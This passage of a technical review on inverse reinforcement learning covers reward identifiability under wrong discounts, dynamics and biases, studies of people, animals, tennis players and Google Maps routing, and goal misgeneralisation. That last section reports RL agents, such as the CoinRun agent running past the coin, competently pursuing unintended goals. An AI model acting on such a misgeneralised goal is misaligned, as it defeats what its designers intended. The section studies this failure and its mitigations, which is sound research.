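| Dynamics | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The second row covers people who are more careful in some situations than in others. Someone who drives attentively on motorways and carelessly near home has a β that varies with the state. If we assumed a single β, we would misjudge how much she minds each mistake, but not which actions she considers best.

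### How wrong the reward can be

These results classify a reward as either equivalent to the true one or not, so they can't distinguish small errors from large ones. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount or model of the dynamics would give a reward with nearly the right optimal policies. They examined this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) using STARC, a measure of distance between rewards.

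The distance compares a standard version of each reward. Among all the versions that differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution, the standard one has the smallest sum of squared entries, rescaled so that this sum is 1. The distance is half the straight-line distance between the two standard versions, treated as vectors. It is 0 when the rewards rank policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.71 when the vectors are at right angles. If a robot switches to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as its current one, its loss under the true reward is at most a constant times the distance, as a share of the difference between the best and worst achievable scores.

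For the agent that was right 90% of the time, the standardised rewards are:

| | Stay in s0 | Switch in s0 | Stay in s1 | Switch in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −0.24 | −0.12 | 0.84 | −0.48 |
| Inferred reward | −0.67 | 0.22 | 0.67 | −0.22 |

The distance between them is 0.31, even though they have the same optimal policy.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's assumed discount is even slightly wrong, no guarantee can place the inferred reward closer than 0.5 to the true one. This holds whenever the agent's actions affect where it goes. The proof uses two rewards that differ by potential shaping at one discount. They produce the same policy at that discount but can rank policies in nearly opposite orders at another, so any reward the observer infers must be about 0.5 or more from one of them.

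The soft-optimal agent in the two-state example has a discount of 0.5. Suppose an observer thinks it is 0.6. The observer can still use the formula r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − 0.6E[v(s′)] with any v. Choosing 0 for s0 and 50 for s1 gives:

| State | Action | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | stay | −0.88 |
| s0 | switch | −30.53 |
| s1 | stay | 19.77 |
| s1 | switch | 48.42 |

This reward fits the policy perfectly at a discount of 0.6. But at the agent's real discount, the best plan for this reward is to leave s1 immediately and stay in s0 forever, which yields zero true reward.

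This failure requires both the wrong discount and the freedom to choose v. If the observer removes that freedom by correctly assuming that switching earns nothing, the wrong discount causes only a small error. The observer then infers rewards of 0.04 for staying in s0 and 0.96 for staying in s1, when the true values are 0 and 1.

The theorem also compares both rewards at a single discount, though they may not be used that way in practice. If the robot plans with the same wrong discount that the observer used, v cancels out again. The robot then behaves as if its reward were the log-policy reward and its discount were 0.6, and in this example it correctly goes to s1 and stays. For a soft-optimal agent whose log-probabilities are bounded, the resulting loss shrinks to zero as the error in the discount does. Reusing the observer's discount works only if the agent's impatience is part of what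 it wants. If a person's short-sightedness is a mistake that the robot should correct, the robot needs to plan with a different discount from the one that produced her choices, and v matters again.

Skalse and Abate use S′-redistribution instead of shaping to prove the same limit of 0.5 for errors in the dynamics, however small. The error may be the observer's mistake about the environment or the agent's false belief, unknown to the observer. A robot can't cancel the second kind of error by planning with the agent's false beliefs, because its actions take effect in the real world.

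They also consider errors that change the policy only slightly. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for staying in s1 rank policies in opposite orders. Yet a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 stays in s1 50.4% of the time under the first and 49.8% under the second. An observer who misestimates this frequency by one percentage point could infer the opposite of what the agent wants. The same is true of every planner whose policies change continuously with the reward, so neither noisy model guarantees a distance below 1 when the policy is slightly wrong.

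Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because adding 100 to every reward in both cases makes the rewards large but leaves the agent almost indifferent. To rule such cases out, the observer would have to assume that the agent's advantages are neither tiny nor extremely large. The observer can reasonably assume this about someone who clearly cares about a task, but not about every choice a person faces.

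These are all worst-case results, so a single badly behaved pair of rewards is enough to prove each one. Restricting the possible rewards can remove such pairs. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, the observer knows that only one transition earns any reward, and the discount then has no effect on which policies are optimal. The two-state example has a reward of this kind. An observer who wrongly assumed that only one transition earns any reward would exclude the true reward.

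### People who don't discount exponentially

The standard planners each discount rewards by a constant factor per step. Behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a reward n steps away counting about 1/(1 + kn) as much as one now, for some constant k. With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person would choose 10 today over 15 tomorrow, because the 15 counts as only 7.5. She would also choose 15 in eleven days over 10 in ten days, since these count as 1.25 and 0.91, but on the tenth day she would switch to the 10.

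If a noisy agent discounts exponentially, its policy contains enough information to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that this generally fails for other kinds of discounting, including hyperbolic. In these cases, IRL with the right planner model still can't recover enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even in principle.

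A small example shows how this can happen. On Sunday, someone decides whether to join a savings scheme. On Monday, members can take a payment at once or wait until Tuesday for a different one. Rewards today, tomorrow and the day after count as 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and on Sunday people expect to follow whichever plan looks best to them then. Compare two people with these rewards:

| | Joining | Monday payment | Tuesday payment |
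|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Beth | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On Sunday, joining is worth 0.6 to both Anna and Beth. Anna expects to wait for Tuesday's payment, which is worth 1.8/3 = 0.6 to her on Sunday. Beth gets 0.5 from joining and expects to take Monday's payment, which adds 0.1. On Monday, both value taking the payment at once 0.1 more than waiting. If they choose by a softmax of these values, Anna's choice probabilities are the same as Beth's on each day.

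But on Sunday Anna would want to commit herself to waiting, and Beth would not. A helper who wanted to carry out their Sunday plans couldn't tell which of them to hold back on Monday, however many such choices they saw the two make. With exponential discounting this conflict can't arise, because whichever payment looks better on Sunday still looks better on Monday.

The example takes Sunday's view as correct. A helper could instead respect what each person wants on Monday, and would then know what to do. A person's choices can't determine which of the two views counts as her goal, so deciding between them requires a normative assumption.

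### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. In its setup, the reward has a known form with unknown parameters θ, and the observer chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. The error in the human model is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real policy. This is the average amount by which the model underestimates the log-probability of the person's actions, and it is zero only if the two policies match. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

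Their first theorem shows that a small error in the assumed model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, there is a real policy that is arbitrarily close to the model and under which the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but the observer infers a reward whose squared error is more than half of the largest possible value.

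The construction relies on the fact that a continuous action can fall in an extremely narrow range. Suppose a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if θ is low and high numbers if θ is high, and the observer sees a single high number. Under the assumed model, the observer concludes that θ is high. But perhaps people with a θ below 0.001 have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to choose numbers extremely close to the observed one. The range is so narrow that the quirk barely changes their overall behaviour, but it makes a very low θ by far the best explanation of the observed choice.

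Hong and colleagues consider such a quirk unlikely, since it has to match the very actions that happen to be in the data. Their second theorem excludes it by assuming that both the real and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, this means that as a reward parameter increases, an action that has started to become less popular can't become more popular again. It also requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. The average squared error in the reward is then at most

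(2/c) × the average KL divergence in the states the person visits

Improving the human model therefore lowers the limit on the error in proportion.

This limit is less useful when c is small, and c can be very small for a competent agent. Suppose an agent chooses once between an action worth θ and one worth 0, following a softmax with β = 1. If it takes the first action with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p). When θ can be as high as 1, p can reach 0.73 and 2/c is about 10. When θ can be as high as 4.6, p can reach 0.99 and 2/c is about 200. The closer the agent comes to always choosing correctly, the less its choices show about the size of θ, so a small error in the model can shift the estimate further.

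Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the KL divergence itself for two common biases. If the real and assumed discounts are γ and γ̃, there are |A| actions, and rewards never exceed R_max in size, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ))

For false beliefs about the dynamics, the limit is 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest total difference between the real and believed probabilities for any action. These limits are very loose. In the two-state example, with discounts of 0.5 and 0.6, the first formula gives 2, but the actual divergence between the two soft-optimal policies is below 0.001 in both states.

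The two groups of researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. Doubling a reward changes its parameters a lot without changing which behaviour is best, while a tiny reward and its negative have similar parameters but rank behaviours in opposite orders. They add that Hong and colleagues assume that only one θ fits the data best, which is usually false, and that log-concavity is hard to interpret or check. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and describe a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity.

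Much of the apparent conflict arises because Hong and colleagues assume that θ is unique. The worst failures from a wrong discount or wrong dynamics involve rewards that even the correct model couldn't have told apart. Assuming a unique θ excludes those failures, just as fixing the reward for switching did in the two-state example. An accurate planner model is therefore most useful to an observer who has already dealt with the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known.

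### Simulated agents with known biases

Simulations can show how much error natural biases cause when the true reward is known. In the first experiments by Hong and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid that contains lava, a goal with an unknown reward θ greater than 1, and a "waypoint" with a reward of 1, where the agent can get stuck. Each move has a 30% chance of going in a different direction. The experiments used three layouts with the waypoint in different places.

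Hong and colleagues gave the simulated agents one of two biases. Some agents underestimated the chance of an accidental move, a bias that psychologists call the illusion of control. Others were myopic, with a discount factor below the true one. The observer assumed that every agent was soft-optimal, with correct beliefs and the correct discount factor. The researchers calculated the frequency of each choice exactly instead of sampling it, so none of the error came from too little data.

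Myopia can make an observer underestimate how much an agent values the goal. Suppose the goal takes four steps longer to reach than the waypoint. With a discount of 0.9, an optimal agent prefers the goal if 0.9⁴θ > 1, or θ > 1.52. With a discount of 0.7, it prefers the goal only if θ > 4.16. If θ is 3, the myopic agent chooses the waypoint, and an observer who assumes a discount of 0.9 concludes that θ is below 1.52. Illusion of control causes the opposite error. An agent that underestimates the danger of the lava will take a risky path to the goal, and the observer will overestimate how much it values the goal.

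In all three layouts, the error in θ grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the real and assumed policies. The divergence also tracked this error more closely than the size of the bias did. In one layout, false beliefs about accidental moves increased the reward error unusually fast, but they also changed the agent's behaviour unusually fast.

Hong and colleagues again found that small divergences led to small errors in the inferred parameter when they tested Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. That parameter was the pad's horizontal position, and the assumed model was a nearly optimal policy trained by reinforcement learning. Some simulated players misjudged how much the engines would accelerate the craft, and others had stopped training early, like people still learning the game. A test with a policy trained on recordings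 of ten people gave a similar result.

These experiments support the claim that natural biases do less harm than adversarial ones. But each had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Because the rest of the reward was known, an observer couldn't mistake a bias for an unusual preference for particular squares or actions. The simulations therefore don't test the cases that matter most for the negative theorems.

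Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found much larger effects from assuming the wrong planner. In *Human irrationality* (2021), they simulated biased agents in randomly generated MDPs and in a driving environment, and compared an observer who knew the agent's bias with one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. The second observer's inferences were far worse in both settings, including when the simulated driver was myopic.

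Chan and colleagues also tested observers who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases they still did much better than observers who assumed Boltzmann rationality. An observer of a myopic driver did better even when it assumed the wrong form of myopia. In practice, then, recognising that someone is short-sighted may matter more than measuring how short-sighted she is.

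They also found, as Hong and colleagues report, that an observer who knows the type of irrationality can sometimes learn more from an irrational agent than from an optimal one. This is possible because a bias can make behaviour depend on the reward in ways that optimal behaviour doesn't.

For example, suppose a café offers a reward of 1 and a restaurant three steps beyond it offers θ. Two steps before the café, a driver can stay on the main road, which passes the café and continues to the restaurant, or take a very slightly more convenient side road that leads only to an equivalent café. A driver with a known exponential discount factor γ goes to the restaurant if γ³θ > 1 and otherwise takes the side road. Her choice reveals only whether θ is above or below 1/γ³.

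Now suppose she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. She stays on the main road if θ/6 > 1/3, which means θ > 2. Once at the café, she stops if 1 > θ/4, which means θ < 4. If she takes the main road and then stops at the café, an observer who knows she discounts this way can conclude that θ is between 2 and 4, but one who assumes exponential discounting has no consistent explanation for her route.

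### Adding biases and learning them

If the type of bias matters so much, observers need to find out which biases people have. One approach is to take them from psychology. Skalse lists a 2016 model by Evans and colleagues that includes an approximation of hyperbolic discounting, and a 2018 model by Singh and colleagues that allows for different attitudes to risk. Each bias added to the model removes one source of error but leaves any that the researcher didn't think of.

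One easily overlooked source of error is a mistaken assumption about which options a person thinks she has. If a driver passes a cheap petrol station because she doesn't know it exists, an observer who assumes she considered it will conclude that she dislikes it. Skalse and Abate report that a 2020 study by Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that such errors can be catastrophic.

The other approach is to learn the bias from data, as Reddy and colleagues did in 2018 for false beliefs about dynamics. People who operate a robot arm may move it badly because they misjudge how it responds to the controls, and a robot that assumes they understand the controls may infer the wrong goal. Hong and colleagues report that explicitly learning what the operator believes about the dynamics made the inferred reward more accurate.

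Learning a bias and a reward from the same choices brings back the ambiguity, even when the observer knows almost everything about the planner. Suppose an agent in the two-state world is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and switching earns nothing in either state. The observer doesn't know the discount or the two rewards for staying. If the agent behaves like the original Boltzmann-rational agent, each row of this table explains its policy exactly:

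| Discount | Reward for staying in s0 | Reward for staying in s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The agent may be impatient and dislike staying in s0, or patient and quite enjoy it. In all three cases it chooses the worse action 38% of the time in s0 and 18% of the time in s1.

A task with a known reward can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the observer also sees the agent play a game on the same two states, with rules that make staying in s1 worth 1 and everything else worth 0. The agent stays in s0 45% of the time if its discount is 0.2, 38% if it is 0.5 and 31% if it is 0.8. The observer can therefore infer the discount from how often the agent stays in s0, then use it to find the reward in the original task.

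This works only if the agent has the same discount in both tasks. A person might play patiently for points but spend money impatiently. The game shows what the planner does with one reward, but by the no-free-lunch theorem, it could do something entirely different with another. Assuming that a single unknown number, such as a discount, carries over is simple and sometimes plausible. Assuming that an entire unknown planner carries over is a much stronger assumption, because the observer must extrapolate from the rewards it has seen to all those it hasn't.

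In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks. Skalse reports that they learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group concluded that learning biases is hard without prior knowledge about them. The similarity between tasks doesn't replace that knowledge, because if the person's bias affects every task in the same way, a reward that includes the bias as a preference may also explain all the demonstrations.

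Chan and colleagues' results suggest a more modest approach, in which psychologists specify the type of bias and the observer estimates only its strength. The observer then has fewer numbers to learn, and degenerate pairs are impossible if the reward is also restricted in form. This approach assumes that psychologists have identified the right biases and that a person's decisions in one kind of task reliably predict her decisions in another.

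### The reward that the experimenter chose

The table of discounts also shows a limit of every simulation in which an experimenter scores the inferred reward. Suppose one laboratory programs an agent with a discount of 0.5 and a reward of 1 for staying in s1, and another programs an agent with a discount of 0.2 and rewards of 1.25 for staying in s1 and −0.25 for staying in s0. The two agents produce the same data, so any algorithm given the same assumptions in both laboratories will infer the same reward. If it infers the first reward, the first laboratory will report a success and the second an error.

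Neither laboratory would be wrong, because each agent's program contains the reward its experimenter wrote. But the score depends on how the experimenter divided reward from planner before the agent acted. A high score shows that the algorithm's assumptions match that division. Researchers can't calculate the same score for a person, because she has no such program for them to consult. An algorithm that always recovers the reward of a simulated myopic driver may still mistake a real driver's preferences for myopia.

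## Evidence from people and animals

Researchers who study real behaviour have no programmed reward to check their inferences against. They have instead compared their inferences with the conclusions of human observers, acted on them to see whether the subject does better, or measured how well they predict further choices, but a wrong explanation can pass any of these tests.

### Agreement with human observers

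People infer one another's goals and beliefs every day, usually both at once. In 2017 Baker and colleagues studied this by showing observers a student walking round a campus looking for lunch. A building hides one of the places where food trucks park. Suppose he passes a Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds a Lebanese truck and comes back to the Korean one. A natural conclusion is that he wanted a third kind of food and thought he might find it behind the building.

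*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, the resulting paper, compares such judgements with a model that weighs combinations of goals and beliefs. In the similar calculation in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), the observer multiplies the prior probability of a goal by three probabilities at every step:

P(action | belief, goal) × P(next state | state, action) × P(belief | state)

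The last term is an assumption about what someone in a given position would believe, for example that the student can't know what is behind the building until he looks. Separating beliefs from wants depends largely on this term. Without this assumption or a similar one, an observer could pair almost any belief with a want that explains the route.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added hyperbolic discounting. Their algorithm takes a route on a small map and jointly infers the agent's preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and whether the agent foresees its own changes of mind. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one episode the agent sets off towards the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A closer branch was available from the start,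 so the route makes little sense for an agent that wanted doughnuts all along. If the agent knows the map, the algorithm infers that the agent either acts very randomly or slightly prefers the café and didn't foresee the temptation.

Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with people's. They told 120 participants that the agent knew the map, and showed them two earlier trips to the café. These participants rated temptation as the best explanation, except when the agent took a long way round, where they favoured avoiding temptation. Another 71 participants saw similar routes without that background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, the agent might not have known that the closer branch was open. The algorithm ranked the explanations in the same way.

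In a last test the agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 59% that the agent preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 participants, 27 (54%) thought the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority in agreement with their algorithm, but it is weak evidence, since if participants had guessed at random, at least 27 would have picked the café about a third of the time.

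The researchers constructed the routes, so there was no real diner whose preferences people or the algorithm could infer correctly. Even perfect agreement between them would show only that the algorithm's assumptions about temptation and ignorance match people's. Behaviour can't supply these normative assumptions, and if people's are wrong, the algorithm's are wrong too. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a different standard.

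### Acting on an inferred belief

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred what people believed about a game's physics and tested the inference by using it to help them play. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, trying to land between two flags without crashing. The researchers treated the game's reward as known and assumed that each player was soft-optimal given her own idea of the physics. They searched 100 random settings of engine power, game speed and five other parameters for the one that best explained how people played. The best-fitting setting made the game slower than the real one. Players behaved as if they underestimated gravity, and they crashed often.

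Knowing the reward isn't enough to identify a player's beliefs from a single task. She might believe that every action leads straight to the best possible state, in which case nothing she does counts as a mistake. Reddy and colleagues made this explanation harder to sustain by using nine landing sites and assuming that a player has the same beliefs about physics at all of them.

The computer then used the inferred beliefs to assist players. When a player pressed a key, it worked out where she expected the craft to go and fired the engines that would actually take it there. Each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first. Assisted players landed more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 without assistance to 5.25 with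 it, although the computer was overriding their keys, and their enjoyment rose from 3.92 to 5.92. If they had been crashing because they liked to fly fast, this assistance should have annoyed them.

The experiment is better evidence against the explanation that players like speed than for the explanation that they misunderstand the physics. Assistance also made the craft fly 30% slower, which would help someone who understood the physics but couldn't plan quickly enough. Reddy and colleagues raise a version of this explanation, in which people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified model to save effort. A third condition that slowed the craft by 30% without using the inferred beliefs could have helped to distinguish a false belief from difficulty planning. The difference would matter to an instructor deciding whether to explain gravity or let the player practise.

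Reddy and colleagues learned simulated players' false beliefs from tasks with known rewards, and could then infer the players' rewards accurately in new tasks. An algorithm that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this method.

### Animals

An experimenter can tell a human player the rules, but a mouse has to work out what earns food. *Inverse Rational Control: Inferring What You Think from How You Forage* (2018) describes a method that treats an animal as rational given its own beliefs about the world, which may be false. The researcher looks for the beliefs and rewards that best explain what the animal does. Kwon and colleagues extended the method to continuous movement in 2020 and showed that it could recover the internal models of simulated agents.

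A real animal's beliefs and rewards can compensate for each other exactly. Suppose a mouse will climb a barrier up to 10 cm high to reach a box that sometimes contains a pellet. It may expect a pellet every time and consider one worth a 10 cm climb, or expect a pellet half the time and consider one worth a 20 cm climb. Doubling the food wouldn't distinguish these explanations if the mouse values it twice as much, because both predict a climb of 20 cm. A transparent lid would distinguish them, because a mouse that can see the pellet no longer has to guess. It should then climb 10 cm under the first explanation and 20 cm under the second. This test assumes that the sight of food doesn't make the mouse hungrier.

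### Mistakes, beliefs and tastes in tennis

In professional tennis the reward seems obvious, because players want to win. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) took winning the service game as the server's reward and studied whether he aims to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. In equilibrium, a server who mixes the three must have the same chance of winning with each, or he would gain by using the best one more. Anderson and colleagues rejected this equality for most of the elite players they analysed. They also calculated the best direction at every score, assuming that the receiver didn't adapt. Serving this way would raise Nadal's estimated chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. They found significant gains in all 94 combinations of server, receiver and surface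 for which they had enough data.

To explain the apparent mistakes, they fitted three planners, which look ahead over the whole service game, the current point or only the current serve. The single-serve planner usually failed, because players choose differently on first and second serves. The whole-game planner could explain the choices only if servers were far more pessimistic about their chances than the record justified. The single-point planner usually fitted best. Under that planner, servers respond almost optimally to their beliefs, and the mistakes come from false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths. The choice of planner therefore depended partly on which beliefs seemed credible.

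There may be less to explain than these figures suggest. In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit the equilibrium theory very closely, and women's somewhat less so. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result mainly to modelling the service game as a whole rather than each point as a separate game.

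Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used data from the same public charting project to study how much risk players take on a serve, but made the opposite assumption, that they maximise perfectly. When a player serves more cautiously than would win him the most points, Dupuy infers that he enjoys winning rallies. In the model, a point won directly from the serve has a utility of 1, and a point won in a rally has a utility of β. Dupuy estimated a β above 1 for 119 of 151 players, significantly so for 76. He calculates that without this taste for rallies, the share of points players win on their serve would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. This would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000.

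But a player with no such taste would behave identically if he overestimated his chance of winning rallies by the same factor. Suppose a player has two possible second serves:

| Serve | Lands in | Wins directly, if in | Wins in a rally, if in | Chance of winning the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 10% | 42% | 49.4% |
| Risky | 85% | 25% | 35% | 51.0% |

The risky serve wins more points. But if a player counts rally wins for 20% more (a β of 1.2), the cautious serve scores 0.574 and the risky one 0.570, so he chooses the cautious serve. A player who only wants to win makes the same choice if he believes that he wins 50.4% and 42% of these rallies instead of 42% and 35%. A coach would help the second player by correcting his beliefs, but the first might already know the figures and like playing this way.

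Dupuy supports his interpretation with players' statements that they want to enjoy themselves. He also notes that top players spend about 90% of their practice on rallies, although servers win about 45% of their points on unreturned serves. The practice time is weak evidence, because a player who overestimated how much rallies matter would train the same way, and players also need rally strokes when their opponent serves.

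### Predicting 110 million trips

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, aimed instead to suggest routes that people would choose. They wanted a reward because it is convenient to store. The system calculates one number for each road segment in advance, then uses a fast search to find the best route to any destination. A policy would need separate probabilities for every destination.

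The measure of success was how often the suggested route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6% with the learned reward. For mopeds and scooters in nine test cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The published gains of 16% and 24% are relative to the starting figures. Even with the learned reward, about half of the suggested driving routes did not match the route taken.

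The same nine cities provide a comparison of planners. Each planner in the table has its own fitted reward, of the same flexible form.

| Method | Driving routes matched | Moped and scooter routes matched |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Planner that always takes the best route | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Soft-optimal | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Soft-optimal for a few steps, then the best route | 50.3% | 55.6% |

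Barnes and colleagues suggest that the last planner does best because people consider many routes nearby and simplify further ahead. That is plausible, but the three noisy planners differ by less than one percentage point, and the paper uses a lenient significance threshold of p < 0.122. An engineer could use any of the three, but the results give little basis for choosing one as an account of how drivers think or what they like.

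Fixing the planner would not identify the reward either, because rewards that differ only by potential shaping would still fit the same behaviour. For example, we can't tell from trips alone whether drivers dislike entering a roundabout or leaving it.

Some of the learned rewards have little to do with preferences. On one road in Nottingham, the map wrongly recorded a gated segment as private, although nobody ever closes the gate. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large bonus for the segment that cancelled the map's mistake. The bonus improves the suggested routes but doesn't reflect a preference for the gate. Models trained in one region also did worse in others. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to local preferences, but local map errors could also contribute.

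The trips also all came from people who were using the app's navigation at the time, so some of them were presumably following its earlier suggestions. A reward fitted to their routes may partly describe their willingness to follow those suggestions. Barnes and colleagues say that their model will have learned some rewards that aren't travellers' true preferences.

### Interventions, changed environments and self-reports

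According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour by Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), researchers can use trips a model hasn't seen before to test its predictions for the same people and roads. To test whether the model has recovered those people's preferences, they need an intervention or data generated from known preferences. Tran and colleagues found that evidence from actual interventions, and from transfer to other road networks, is still limited.

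An intervention is informative only if the rival explanations predict different responses to it. A fixed toll wouldn't distinguish between two rewards that differ only by potential shaping. But suppose drivers avoid a hilly, unlit road. If the council installs lights and the drivers come back, darkness was keeping them away. This assumes that they noticed the lights and that nothing else changed.

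Giving people information is an intervention on their beliefs. Someone could show the cautious tennis server how often he wins rallies. If he served cautiously only because he overestimated his chances in a rally, he should start to take more risks, but if he did so because he likes rallies, he should carry on as before. The test fails if he doesn't believe the figures, or if reading them makes him enjoy rallies less.

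Researchers can change the environment to test whether one explanation covers several situations, as Reddy and colleagues did with their nine landing sites. The test depends on the player having the same beliefs in every situation. If she learns as she plays, the researcher may mistake her progress for a change of goal.

People can be wrong about what they are trying to do, even in simple tasks, so asking them may not reveal their goals. Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, asked eight university players to point out the best places to aim their serves, marked those places with tape, and had the players hit 567 serves at them. In 57 of 64 combinations of player, target area and first or second serve, the stated target was closer to the lines than the centre of where the serves landed was.

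All eight players said they would aim at the same places on first and second serves, but the gap between their stated targets and their actual serves was largest on second serves, where a fault loses the point. Sandholtz and colleagues also calculated each player's best target from his accuracy, taking winning the point as the reward and estimating win probabilities from professional matches. The players' serves were much closer to these best targets than their stated targets were. A researcher who relied on the stated targets would therefore have thought the players more reckless than they were.

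The serves don't show what the players intended, either. The players may have aimed further inside than they said, without realising it, or aimed at the tape and consistently missed on the safe side. Assuming that people can report their intentions accurately is as questionable as assuming that their actions reveal them.

A researcher can learn more about a person's goals by combining checks that rely on different assumptions. Suppose the cautious server sees his record, starts to serve harder and says he had thought he was better in rallies. Anyone who still believes he served cautiously for pleasure must suppose that the statistics changed his tastes and that he is wrong about his own reasons. An unknown planner could produce both effects, so the no-free-lunch theorem still applies. But a researcher who assumes that reading a table of results doesn't change someone's tastes can reject the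 pleasure explanation. His earlier serves alone would not have justified rejecting it, however many the researcher had observed.

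## Evidence from trained neural networks

Researchers can examine a trained neural network much more closely than they can a tennis player. They know which reward they trained it on, can run identical copies of it in hundreds of situations, and can read and change any number inside it. But they don't write its goal directly, the way an experimenter does for a simulated agent. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, until its behaviour gets a high reward, and any goal it ends up with is a by-product.

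### Why a known training reward leaves the goal open

During training, two goals that produce the same behaviour earn the same reward, so the reward can't select between them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal.

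Although the designers knew the reward, they were in much the same position as an observer using IRL who has seen only the training levels. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity, which new environments can remove. The failure itself had more than one explanation, since the agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall. To find out which, the researchers built levels with a wall the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right each time.

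An agent that does badly in a new environment may be pursuing a different goal or no goal at all. To distinguish these cases, Langosco and colleagues compare the probability of the agent's path if it is pursuing a goal with the path's probability if the agent is following an arbitrary rule. They tested this on a small grid where every candidate goal was to reach one particular square. The calculated probability of pursuing a goal was above 99.9% for an agent that went to the goal's old location and 7% for one that got stuck. These results depend on the short list of candidate goals. If any reward function were allowed, one equal to the logarithm of the stuck agent's policy would explain its behaviour perfectly.

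More varied training often corrects the failure. In CoinRun, the failure became much rarer when the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese, it kept using the cheese's usual corner as a guide unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

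*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly when it continued to learn on levels with displaced coins but received no reward information there. The rewards it had received earlier fitted both goals, so something else must have favoured the coin, presumably an assumption in the learning algorithm.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their worst expected regret instead of maximising their average reward. Suppose one level in a thousand has a displaced coin, and an agent that ignores the coin loses 10 there. Its average loss is only 0.01, which approximate training may never correct, but its worst loss is 10. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid-world tests, current regret-based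 methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find the policy that the theorem concerns. These methods also need a level generator that can produce levels where the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour.

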